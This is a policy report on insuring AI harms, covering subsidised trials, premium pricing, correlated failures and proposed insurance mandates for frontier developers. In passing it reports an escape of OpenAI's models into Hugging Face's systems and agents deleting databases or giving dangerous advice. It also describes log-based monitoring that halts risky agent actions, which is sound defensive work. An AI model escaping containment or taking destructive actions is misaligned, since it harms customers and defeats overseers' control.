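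The limits are small compared with the largest claims. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million while facing claims for billions, and CSIS presents the specialist insurers' limits of $25–50 million as a serious shortfall. That is true for developers, but a shop with twelve staff is unlikely to need anywhere near $25 million. Its harder problem is finding an insurer that wants its business. AXA XL's 2024 addition to its cyber policies, for example, covers firms that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. The newer small-firm policies from HSB and Cowbell are meant to fill this gap.

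### What 600 insurance buyers said

The Geneva Association's survey is the most widely quoted evidence of demand. More than 90% of respondents saw a need for insurance against generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it.

The survey took place online in February 2025, with 100 respondents in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. Respondents had to know roughly what generative AI is, use it at work, have bought or renewed business insurance in the past three years, and have a say in insurance decisions. These criteria are a sensible way to find likely customers, but they exclude firms that have never bought insurance, the firms that a government trying to raise uptake would most want to reach.

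Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution in interpreting it. There are several good reasons for that advice:

- **Respondents had no policy to judge.** They chose a percentage range without seeing a limit, a price or a list of exclusions. A firm that spends $5,000 a year on insurance and accepts a 10% rise is offering $500, and an insurer may have nothing useful to sell at that price.
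- **Saying yes cost nothing.** In the Indonesian trial, many households did not even try to register for free cover. Firms with an insurance manager are more organised than most households, but they also have budgets and other priorities.
- **Many firms thought they already had cover.** Over 60% of those with more than 50 staff believed their existing policies covered generative AI risks. Jia and colleagues treat this belief as a sign of demand. It could just as well make a firm turn down a separate policy, at least until an insurer rejects a claim.

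Over 70% of firms with more than 50 staff said they would pay at least 10% extra, compared with less than 40% of the smallest firms (up to 20 staff). The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to what a shop like the heater seller would do, even if every respondent answered sincerely.

The survey also asked which kind of policy should cover these risks, and respondents could choose more than one. The most popular answer was an existing cyber policy, while just over 40% saw a place for separate AI insurance. A subsidy limited to stand-alone policies might therefore attract fewer firms than one that also paid for an AI extension to a policy they already hold.

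### Can insurers price the risk?

Jia and colleagues also judged generative AI against nine criteria for insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner proposed in 1982. It got the worst rating on three: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and information asymmetry, meaning that the buyer knows things the insurer can't check.

CSIS reports these ratings inconsistently. Its detailed discussion gives the correct three, but its list of key judgments replaces average loss with loss frequency. The difference matters to insurers. A lack of data on frequency should ease with time, because Jia and colleagues expect AI losses to become frequent enough to study in the medium term. They also stress that the ratings are subjective and meant to start a discussion.

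The difficulty of estimating an average loss seems a weaker argument against insuring AI harms than CSIS suggests. Its examples range from C$812 in the Air Canada chatbot case to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement, but no insurer would put those in one pool. An insurer that covers small retailers needs to know how much a retailer typically loses when its chatbot goes wrong, and those losses surely vary much less.

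Trout argues that a lack of past claims matters less than people think, because insurers can test AI systems cheaply by trying to make them fail. Trout's best example is nuclear power, where by the 1970s insurers with very little data had estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. That proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. However, a reactor changes slowly, while a developer can replace the model behind a shop's agent several times a year. And testing the agent shows how often it gives dangerous advice, but not how often a customer follows that advice, gets hurt and sues.

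### Differences the insurer can't see

Two shops using the same model can present very different risks if one lets its agent send quotes unchecked and the other only uses it to draft emails that a person reads. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, simulated an insurer charging every user of an AI product the same price. In the simulation, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000–20,000 for each task the agent carried out, while some financial firms paid up to $55,000 too little.

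The dollar amounts depend on losses that Xu and colleagues assumed, so they are a poor guide to real premiums. But the pattern matches the five-group example, where the safer firms left when the subsidy ended.

Xu and colleagues propose setting the price from a log of the agent's actions. Their method scores each action, giving most weight to whether it can be undone, and combines the scores with the value of the customer's data and other assets. In the simulation, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The method performed much worse at predicting failures in 5,000 logs of coding agents. Given one risky run and one safe run, it would rank them correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a machine-learning model that used the raw logs.

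So an insurer with full access to the logs would still misprice many firms. The logs may be more useful for preventing losses. If an insurer can see that an agent is about to delete a customer database, it can require a person to approve the step, which makes sense whenever the review costs less than the expected claim it avoids. Shavell's argument for compulsory cover relies on insurers being able to observe this kind of care, but a small shop would have to let its insurer watch its agent at work.

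In the Geneva survey, firms that used generative AI daily or had suffered a severe failure were more willing to pay for cover, which Jia and colleagues see as potential adverse selection. But an insurer can ask how often a firm uses AI and whether it has had a severe failure, and set the premium accordingly.

### One model, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when policyholders' losses are unrelated. If thousands of firms rely on the same AI model, one faulty update could harm all their customers in the same week.

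Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 1% chance a year of a $20,000 loss from their AI agent. The insurer expects claims of $2 million a year, or $200 a shop, in both of these cases:

| | Each shop's agent fails separately | One shared model fails for every shop |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given shop has a loss | 1% | 1% |
| Claims in a typical year | $1.6–2.4 million | Nothing |
| Claims in the worst year of a typical century | About $2.5 million | $200 million |

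The two cases are the same for the shop, but in the second the insurer has to pay 100 years' worth of expected claims at once. Signing up more shops doesn't help, because each one adds to the claims in the bad year.

Xu and colleagues give a formula for the cases in between. Let *q* be the chance of a shared failure in a given year, *S* the average claim per policyholder if it happens, and *I* the average claim if it doesn't. As the number of policyholders grows, the variance of the average claim falls towards *q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)² but not below it. In the example with the shared model, *q* is 0.01, *S* is $20,000 and *I* is zero. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is then about $1,990 per shop, ten times the expected claim, compared with about $20 if the failures were separate.

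Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Insurers can respond to this risk with low limits, reinsurance or an exclusion for shared failures, each of which makes the cover less valuable or more expensive.

The example probably exaggerates the danger, since the same faulty model does more harm in some places than in others. A shop where a person approves every quote might lose nothing. Other kinds of shared software have also caused losses on this scale without ending the cyber market. Trout puts the global cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion, and that of a faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024 at tens of billions. But insurers sometimes withdraw after a shock. They paid $32.5 billion after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then quickly limited or stopped terrorism cover.

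A subsidised trial would be unlikely to reveal this risk. If the yearly chance of a shared failure is 1%, there is a 98% chance that none will happen during a two-year trial. The insurer would look very profitable and the shops would receive few payouts, but neither would have learned much about shared failures, which are the most important source of loss.

### China's plans for technology insurance

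On 2 March 2026, four Chinese government bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on technology insurance. CSIS reports that the guidelines name AI as a priority for specialised insurance products, along with fields such as quantum technology and robotics. They also call for a national system of risk reserves, with the first pilots around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area.

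The stated purpose of the subsidies is to speed up the use of new technology, rather than to keep firms insured so that injured customers get paid. This affects how long a subsidy is likely to last, because a government that uses cheap insurance to promote an industry has little reason to stop while the industry is still a priority.

CSIS also reports that technology insurance premiums grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7.4% for the whole insurance industry. Technology insurance covers far more than AI, and premium totals don't show how many firms bought policies, how much public bodies paid, or whether any firm renewed without a subsidy.

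In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC is piloting a liability policy for firms that offer generative AI services. It pays if the content infringes someone's copyright, portrait rights or reputation through the firm's negligence or error, provided the victim first makes a formal claim during the policy period. Testudo's cover has the same kind of trigger, so a firm that let the PICC policy lapse after a subsidy would face the same gap. The guidelines, as CSIS describes them, do not set a period of subsidised premiums followed by a full price.

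### Subsidies for new machines and robots

China's longest experience with premium subsidies in this area comes from newly developed equipment, such as large machine tools. A factory may hesitate to buy the first machine of its kind because nobody knows how reliable it is. In 2015 the finance ministry, the industry ministry and the insurance regulator issued rules that let the manufacturer insure the machine for the buyer's benefit. The central government paid 80% of the premium, generally for up to three years. The policy covered defects in the machine and liability for the damage or injury they caused. The government has since revised the scheme.

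This looks like a subsidised trial with a steep price rise at the end, since a manufacturer that had paid 20% of the premium would have to pay five times as much to stay insured. But after three years the machine is no longer new, buyers have seen it work, and the manufacturer may reasonably decide that it no longer needs the insurance. Low retention would then mean that the scheme had worked. A shop's AI agent is different because it can still give dangerous advice in its fourth year, and the model behind it may be newer than the one the shop started with.

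Chinese insurers have also begun to sell policies for robots, and the city of Ningbo pays 80% of the premium, according to trade press reports. The figure would be more informative with a breakdown of what the subsidised policies cover. If a delivery robot falls down a flight of stairs, breaks, and injures a visitor, the owner needs first-party cover for the robot and liability cover for the visitor's claim.

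An owner who gets both kinds of cover at a discount quickly learns whether the damage cover is useful, because robots break. The liability cover may never pay out during the trial. When the price goes up, the owner might well keep the damage cover and drop the liability cover, especially if the business is judgment-proof. Readers of a report that most owners had kept their "robot insurance" could then miss that few injured visitors would be compensated. Ningbo would need to publish separate renewal figures for the two kinds of cover.

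### A liability subsidy about to end in Shanghai

Shanghai's subsidy for biomedical liability insurance is the closest Chinese example of a subsidised trial of liability cover, though it is unrelated to AI. The city pays half the premium for biomedical firms' insurance against liability for harm to people in clinical trials or harm caused by their products. The subsidy applies to policies signed from January 2023 to December 2026. Unless the city extends it, a firm that now pays 50,000 yuan for a 100,000-yuan policy will have to pay the full amount when it renews after that.

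Clinical trial insurance and product liability insurance need separate treatment here too. Trial insurance normally ends with the trial, so a firm that doesn't renew may simply have finished its research. The hospital that hosts the trial may also require insurance regardless of its cost. Product liability insurance is a better test of whether firms stay insured when the subsidy ends, because a firm that sells a medical device this year will usually sell it next year.

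A firm whose policy expires in January 2027 has a good reason to sign a new one in December 2026 and get another subsidised year. There would then be few full-price renewals in early 2027, and a low count in those months would not mean that firms had dropped their insurance. The last subsidised one-year policies will run until late 2027, so complete data on who stayed insured won't be available before 2028.

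Measuring the persistent effect would also require data on biomedical firms without the subsidy, perhaps in a neighbouring province, but those firms may differ in size, products and the demands of local hospitals.

For the older Chinese schemes, no public data appear to show how many manufacturers kept insuring equipment after their three years of subsidy ended, or how many robot owners in Ningbo have renewed at any price. There also appears to be no published comparison of claims from firms that stayed with claims from firms that left. China has subsidised insurance for new technology for more than a decade, but the published record does not show whether a temporary subsidy has a lasting effect on who is insured.

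## Existing and proposed duties to insure AI systems

The Chinese city of Ningbo pays most of the premium when a robot owner buys insurance. Other governments require insurance for some AI-controlled machines, and several writers in the United States want a similar requirement for companies that build AI models.

### Vehicles and robots that need a permit

A manufacturer must show that it could pay $5 million in damages before testing self-driving vehicles on California's public roads. It can use an insurance policy, a surety bond (another company's promise to pay if the manufacturer doesn't) or a certificate of self-insurance, according to California DMV (2026), a January draft of the state motor vehicle department's revised testing rules. The rules for commercial use, adopted in April as California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, allow the same options. In Great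 Britain, ordinary motor insurance law applies, with an addition for self-driving cars.

| | California, testing | California, commercial use | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have cover | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, on top of the owner's own cover | Whoever uses the vehicle or lets someone else use it |
| Minimum amount | $5 million | $5 million | Unlimited for injuries, £1.2 million per accident for property damage |
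| Accepted proof | Insurance, bond or self-insurance | Insurance, bond or self-insurance | A motor policy |
| What happens without it | The vehicles must stay off public roads | The department may suspend the permit after 30 days' notice | The user commits an offence, and police can seize the vehicle |

California's $5 million requirement is the same for a manufacturer with one van as for one with thousands of taxis, and manufacturers can meet it without an insurer. Under the 2024 text of the California Code of Regulations' *Certificate of Self-Insurance*, a company qualifies for self-insurance during testing if audited accounts show a net worth of at least $5 million over the previous three years. This is in effect a minimum asset requirement of the kind Shavell analysed, and it gives no outside insurer a reason to examine the company's safety.

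The penalty for a lapse in cover could also come sooner. The commercial rules let the department suspend a permit immediately for several reasons, including an imminent hazard, but failing to maintain cover isn't one of them.

Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 gives victims more protection. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim directly, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A policy may exclude payment to an insured person who tampered with the software or ignored a safety-critical update, but the insurer must still pay other victims. The government plans to have the full authorisation scheme for self-driving vehicles in place in the second half of 2027, so insurers have had little chance to show how well this works.

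Since November 2023, South Korea has required operators of safety-certified outdoor mobile robots, such as delivery robots, to hold insurance or join a mutual compensation scheme that pays for harm to other people. Certification allows the robots to use the pavement. Unlike an owner in Ningbo, a South Korean operator can't drop the liability cover and insure only the robot.

These duties are fairly easy to enforce because the machines are visible and their makers or operators need permission before using them. California's department has the identification number and licence plate of every test car, and it can order a fleet off the road. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that in November the department called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after recent incidents. That order was about safety, not insurance, but it gives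 companies good reason to keep their proof of cover up to date.

The heater shop can connect an AI agent to its website in an afternoon without anyone's permission, and no public body would know about the agent until something went wrong. A government could make AI providers ask businesses for proof of insurance before opening accounts for them, but a shop could avoid this by running a model itself. The developers of the most advanced models are much easier to find because there are only a few of them, which is one reason most proposals for compulsory AI insurance start with developers.

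### A narrow mandate for a few developers

The most detailed of these proposals is in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI cover, but AIUC did not fund the research. Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm as well as pay for it, if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions outweigh moral hazard.

Trout argues that this requires two things, the first being a lack of care that the insurer can correct. A firm may take too little care because it has few assets, is racing its rivals, expects a government bailout, or has overconfident founders. Trout expects these problems to be worst for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, who, unlike customers, can't take their business elsewhere.

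The insurer must also have the means and the motive to correct the problem. Trout finds that specialist insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) tend to do this best. Competition weakens the motive. If one insurer spends $1 million teaching its clients how to contain their AI agents, a rival that spent nothing can offer these safer clients a lower premium. American Nuclear Insurers avoids this problem because it has a monopoly on some of the compulsory cover for US reactors. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium according to what the inspectors find.

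Trout then compares two possible mandates for AI.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Which harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons |
| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
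| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude the named harms |
| Accepted insurers | Almost any, including the firm's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers that the firm doesn't own alone |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete for business, do little research, and learn what to charge from claims as they come in. They would exclude catastrophes wherever they legally could. Under the narrow mandate, one disaster could cost the insurer $2 billion, so it would have to study how such a disaster might happen before it set a price.

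This argument is good if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, but weaker if the aim is to make sure that victims get paid. The customer whom the heater shop's agent put in hospital would get nothing under the narrow mandate, but might be paid under a broad one, even if it made no firm safer. The broad mandate would presumably send AIUC more customers, so Trout's preference for the narrow one doesn't look like a simple sales pitch, although a new insurer for frontier developers would need exactly the skills that AIUC sells.

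### Insurers in place of paid auditors

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) also argues for a mandate, but to address a different problem. Several US bills would have private organisations check developers' safety. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Connecticut has created a pilot that lets the state approve up to five such organisations. A California bill that would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits failed this year.

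Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that the developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued securities could shop around for a good rating. An insurer, by contrast, loses its own money if it calls a dangerous developer safe. Weil's example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned down.

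Under this plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it wouldn't have to judge which models were safe. Policies would run for a year and cover the developer as a whole. A big change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment. None of the bills that Weil describes requires insurance, but Weil thinks an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could add that requirement.

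Weil expects competition to make prices accurate, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims and one that charges too much loses clients. Trout instead expects insurers in a new market to undercharge deliberately, to win customers and collect claims data. The jump in cyber premiums after the ransomware wave seems to fit Trout's account better.

Weil also accepts that premiums won't reflect the worst outcomes. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and holds a $2 billion policy. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $2 million. Even Trout's "deep" mandate would therefore put a price on less than half a percent of this risk. Weil responds that the precautions that prevent smaller losses, such as better containment and closer monitoring of agents, also make catastrophes less likely.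 Weil cites the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems, because the same failures could have led to something far worse. That is plausible for accidents of this kind, though a developer could also fix the common failures and neglect the rare ones.

Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of harm beyond the insured amount, as US nuclear operators must after a serious accident. A proposal published by Lawfare would similarly hold frontier developers jointly liable for whatever the responsible firm couldn't pay.

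### A mutual owned by the developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, who all work at AIUC, propose that frontier developers jointly own an insurer. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool safety research. They argue that the courts are too slow for this job, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

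A mutual gives each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. If five developers share a $2 billion claim equally, four of them pay $400 million each for an accident they didn't cause. The most careful developers might therefore stay out of a mutual unless, like nuclear operators, they had to join.

But five members are very few for an insurer. If each paid $100 million a year, a full claim in the first year would leave the mutual $1.5 billion short. It could buy reinsurance, if reinsurers were willing to sell it, or ask its members for more money. They might struggle to raise it just after an AI disaster, when investors would be worried about all of them. The nuclear scheme spreads the same kind of cost much more widely.

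Weil's objection to paid auditors also applies here to some extent, because the developers would own the organisation that judges them. The conflict is much less serious because their own money would be at stake, but Trout (2025) describes how it could return. Under negligence law, a firm usually owes damages only if it took less care than is normal in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore keep claims down by keeping the normal standard low. It would want every member to meet the standard but would have little reason to raise it. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

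### Would the cover exist, and would it pay?

**Insurers may not offer enough cover.** Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for about 6–10% of the limit a year. A $300 million policy would then cost $18–30 million a year, while cyber cover with the same limit would typically cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million. Trout doubts that anyone would sell a policy with a limit much above $500 million.

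Some AI companies already lack enough insurance. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), some have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims, and Anthropic is reportedly paying part of its copyright settlement with its own money.

If nobody sells the required policy, a duty to buy it effectively bans the AI systems it covers. To avoid this, Trout suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual while threatening to make insurers form a joint pool, which would charge more than the mutual. A simpler option is to require only as much cover as insurers will sell and raise the amount later, as the US government did for nuclear power.

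**Large firms may insure themselves.** Many big companies own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. If a developer pays its captive a $50 million premium, both the premium and any loss stay within the group. Trout would not let captives satisfy the mandate, because they would do little to make the parent more careful. If the largest developers used captives, the rest would also have to find cover in a much smaller market.

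A captive can still pay victims if it holds enough money and the parent can't take that money back. So whether to allow captives depends partly on what the mandate is for. California's self-insurance option for vehicles protects victims less than a well-funded captive would, because the manufacturer only has to show its net worth, not set money aside.

**Exclusions may leave little covered.** A developer could satisfy a badly written law with a policy that excludes cyberattacks, infrastructure failures and anything an AI agent does without approval. The law therefore has to specify which harms the policy must cover as well as the minimum limit. The British rule for self-driving cars is a useful model because it requires the insurer to pay an injured pedestrian even if the owner broke the terms of the policy by skipping an update.

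**Small firms may have to stop using AI.** Weil argues that if a company can't afford the premium for what it does, the system is working. That is true if the premium matches the harm. Suppose the heater shop's agent earns it $5,000 a year and causes $3,000 of expected harm. An insurer that knows little about such agents charges $7,000, which includes the cost of an inspection and a margin for its uncertainty. The shop has to switch the agent off, even though the agent earns more than the harm it is expected to cause.

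Trout and Weil mostly avoid this problem by putting the duty on frontier developers. Trout also suggests that if smaller developers had to insure, the required amount could rise with their level of activity. Any mandate that covered ordinary deployers would bring the problem back, and California's flat $5 million requirement would be a poor model for such a mandate.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

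Schwarcz and Wolff doubt it, because they think the obstacles they found in the cyber insurance market are at least as serious for AI. Most public data on AI harms comes from voluntary reports, and companies have good reason to hide their failures. Even developers don't agree on how to secure a model. In a 2025 Accenture survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, only 20% of companies were confident they could protect their generative AI from cyberattacks.

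Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to learn slowly, because AI claims will be spread across many kinds of policy. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests now. The United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure only in 2022, a decade after officials began to hope that insurers would collect such information.

Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price each developer's technology, but replies that they can refuse to cover a developer that lacks a basic protection, as some cyber insurers do. Trout also argues that a crude price can still reduce harm. If the premium rises with the number of customers who use a model, a developer racing for market share has a reason to expand more slowly, even when the premium does not depend on how safe the model is.

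The second point seems right but limited. A price based on size charges a careful developer as much as a careless one, so it rewards developers for doing less rather than for taking more care. It would also be a strange way to treat a model that is safer than the ones it replaces.

Schwarcz and Wolff disagree with Trout less than it appears. Their evidence comes from markets where many insurers compete for thousands of clients, and Trout also expects little from a broad mandate that would create such a market for AI. The evidence for Trout's alternative comes mainly from nuclear power, where government inspectors visit the same plants as insurers, so it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed to the safety record. If a mandate needs government inspectors to work, it can't replace the regulation that Schwarcz and Wolff want, and Trout warns that private oversight could weaken governments'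 own expertise.

### Whether firms will be held liable

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, see less need for intervention because cyber insurance also began very small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They want courts to consider each kind of harm separately, so that doubts about insuring one don't affect the rest. For example, a ruling on who pays for a physical injury needn't decide who pays for other losses.

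The AI insurance market will probably grow, as the cyber insurance market did, but firms with too few assets to pay a court judgment may still buy no cover. Breach-notification laws helped cyber insurance grow, and demand for AI liability cover similarly depends on whether firms expect to lose in court.

Suppose a firm's AI system causes $100,000 of harm a year, and victims can prove their case one time in four. Full liability cover would then pay out $25,000 a year on average. A mandate would make sure successful victims got paid, but the other $75,000 of harm would go uncompensated even though the firm was fully insured.

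The Trump administration has said that it prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports few US precedents on how careful developers must be or how to divide the blame between a developer and the firm that deployed its model. A shop and its AI provider could each reasonably hope that a court would blame the other, which gives both a reason to put off buying insurance.

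In November, the president's AI task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report serious cyber incidents, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Eastland doesn't suggest that this limit on action by regulators would stop an injured customer from suing. More incident reports could help insurers set prices. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also focuses on disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it does not focus on liability for harm, unlike the bill the governor vetoed a year earlier.

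Geistfeld (2026) explains in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many legal scholars who want stricter rules think victims will rarely be able to prove negligence or a defect, because nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision. These scholars would make companies that sell AI commercially pay for the harm regardless of fault, and expect liability insurance to compensate the victims. Geistfeld thinks the standard theory is biased towards this conclusion. In the example above, strict liability would raise the value of full cover from $25,000 to $100,000 and raise the premium just as much, so more firms with few assets would go without cover unless the law required it.

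The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. Tech Policy Press reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal. But the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects that cause injury, property damage or loss of personal data, even without proof of carelessness. Courts can also presume a defect when the technology makes one too difficult to prove.

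The directive contains no duty to insure, and it should raise demand for insurance more among developers than among deployers. A European heater shop that only uses an AI agent generally isn't the agent's manufacturer, so a customer would need another legal basis to sue the shop over the agent's advice. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from 300 wrong quotes.

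## What carries over to AI harm cover, and how a trial could test it

No public body appears to have published a trial in which small firms got subsidised AI liability cover and then had to pay the full price. A sponsor planning one has to rely on evidence from markets where insurance works differently. The table compares the main cases.

| Who was insured | Who received the payout | How often claims occurred | Length of the subsidy | Legal duty | What persisted | Who stayed |
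|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice farmers, Jiangxi | The farmer | 59% of insured households in the first year | One free year, then smaller subsidies | None | Uptake 6 points higher a year later | Mainly farmers who had received a payout |
| Villagers, Ghana | The clinic, for the member's care | 5% of the no-help group used a clinic in six months | One year | Yes, with no penalty | Uptake 17 points higher after three years | Slightly sicker members |
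| Market vendors, Managua | The clinic, for the family's care | When a vendor or child needed care | Two or six months | None | Under 10% of enrollees still paying after a year | Unclear |
| City families, Indonesia | The clinic or hospital | 48% of fully subsidised families in 12 months | One year | Yes, with no penalty in practice | Uptake 3.9 points higher in month 20 | Families that had claimed more |
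| Buyers on US exchanges | The doctor or hospital | When a member needed care | Five years of larger credits | Yes, with no federal penalty since 2019 | Paid cover 13% lower after the cut | Not yet known |
| Small certified firms, UK | The firm and people it had harmed | No public figure | As long as the certificate lasts | None, but some contracts require the certificate | About 85% of certificates renewed | No public figure |
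| Drivers, US | The injured person | Rarely | No subsidy | Yes, often with weak checks | Mandates cut the uninsured share by 2.4 points | Does not apply |

Studies that used lotteries found a lasting rise in insurance uptake in Jiangxi, Ghana and Indonesia. In all three places, the insurance paid for the policyholder's own lost crop or medical care, and public money still covered part of the cost when researchers measured the effect. After a trial, however, the heater shop would pay the whole premium, and its customer would receive the payout. If used to forecast uptake of AI liability cover, the effects in the table are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

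### How many firms would see a claim

Let *q* be the chance that a firm has at least one claim in a year, and *T* the number of years it stays insured. If the risk is the same every year and one year's claims don't affect the next, the chance of at least one claim in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*. At an assumed 1% a year, the chance over a three-year trial is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. Of 1,000 firms, about 30 would have at least one claim during the trial, and about 970 would pay three premiums and get no payout.

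The 1% is only an assumption because, as Xu and colleagues point out, no complete claims histories exist for AI agents yet. The next table shows how many of 1,000 firms would have at least one claim at other rates.

| Yearly chance of a claim | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 96 |
| 5% | 50 | 143 | 401 |
| 20% | 200 | 488 | 893 |

In Jiangxi, receiving a payout made farmers who had paid for their insurance 37 percentage points more likely to buy it again. If a claim had the same effect on firms, 30 claims among 1,000 firms would lead to about 11 extra renewals. The effect on firms may be smaller, because a farmer gets money after a storm, while a firm with a liability claim faces a dispute with a customer, weeks of dealing with lawyers and perhaps a higher premium. But the firm might still value the insurance highly because it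 didn't have to pay the damages itself.

The calculation also treats all firms as equally risky. If 100 of the 1,000 firms instead had a 10% yearly risk and the rest had none, the average would still be 1%, but only 27 firms would have a claim in three years, all of them high-risk. These firms probably had the best reasons to buy insurance anyway.

News of other firms' claims would reach more firms. If each firm also heard about every claim against five others, about 165 of 1,000 would know of at least one claim within three years. Cai and colleagues found that farmers who had refused to pay for insurance but then got it free responded about as much to friends' payouts as to their own. These farmers are the most similar to firms that would buy cover only with a subsidy. But farmers can see a neighbour's flattened rice, whereas firms tend to settle claims quietly. The sponsor would therefore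 have to publish anonymised accounts of what the insurer paid.

Adding first-party cover would help more. If a looping agent or a similar mishap cost 5% of firms money each year, about 143 of 1,000 firms would have a claim of their own within three years. But firms might keep only the first-party cover, like the robot owners in Ningbo.

### Reasons to renew without a claim

**Audits and legal help.** Some firms buy insurance partly for the services that come with it. Trout calls this the specialisation effect and uses it to explain why large firms insure risks they could easily bear themselves. A small firm with no lawyer has even more use for these services, and can benefit from them even in a year without a claim.

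However, an audit is a weaker reason to renew than a service that ends with the policy, such as a legal helpline or continuous monitoring. Suppose an auditor finds that the heater shop's agent answers questions about ventilation without a safety warning. The shop corrects this within a week and keeps the benefit even if it cancels the policy.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring could be worth paying for. Xu and colleagues tested a system that stops an AI agent for review when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. On 1,000 logs from real coding agents, it reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. It sent 19% of tasks for review, compared with 51% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave similar protection. Xu and colleagues assigned the losses by rule, so the test does not show what a real firm would save. A sponsor could offer some firms the services without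 the insurance, to learn which of the two they want to keep.

A firm may stay insured because its contracts require cover and it can't trade without it. CSIS gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil. They could not unload without insurance, so their operators became unwilling to take new cargoes. The heater shop's customers are unlikely to ask for proof of insurance, but an online marketplace might.

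A large subsidised trial could encourage such requirements, since a marketplace can't easily demand a policy that hardly any of its sellers have. The marketplace would then presumably demand the same policy from sellers that never had the subsidy. Uptake would rise in both groups, so comparing them would show no persistent effect even though the trial had caused the rise. To detect the effect, the sponsor would have to compare whole marketplaces or regions.

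HSB sells its AI liability cover through partner insurers, which add it to their own business policies, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*. A shop that renews its general policy would therefore normally keep the AI cover without deciding on it separately. This arrangement could reach many firms, since 91% of companies in a survey reported by HSB (2026) planned to use AI.

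High retention under this arrangement would show very little about whether firms valued the AI cover. This matters to a sponsor who wants to know what the subsidy achieved, though hardly to an injured customer. The sponsor could vary the default at random, as Cai and colleagues did in Jiangxi. In about 40% of their villages, farmers got the insurance unless they signed to refuse it, and in the rest they had to sign to buy it. An AI trial could renew some firms' policies automatically and ask other firms to confirm, while clearly showing both groups the full price. It should count payments several months later as well as renewals.

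### When only the insurer learns

Even if 970 firms learn nothing from the trial, the insurer gets data on all 1,000. Suppose an average claim costs $60,000. If each firm has a 1% chance of a claim each year, expected claims are $600 per firm per year. An insurer that fears the risk could be 2% has to allow for $1,200, before its own costs.

With 1,000 firms insured for three years, the insurer would expect 30 claims. If it saw 30, the true yearly rate would probably lie between 0.7% and 1.4%, and the insurer could stop allowing for a rate as high as 2%. With only 100 firms, it would expect three claims, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. A small pilot would therefore do little to lower the price.

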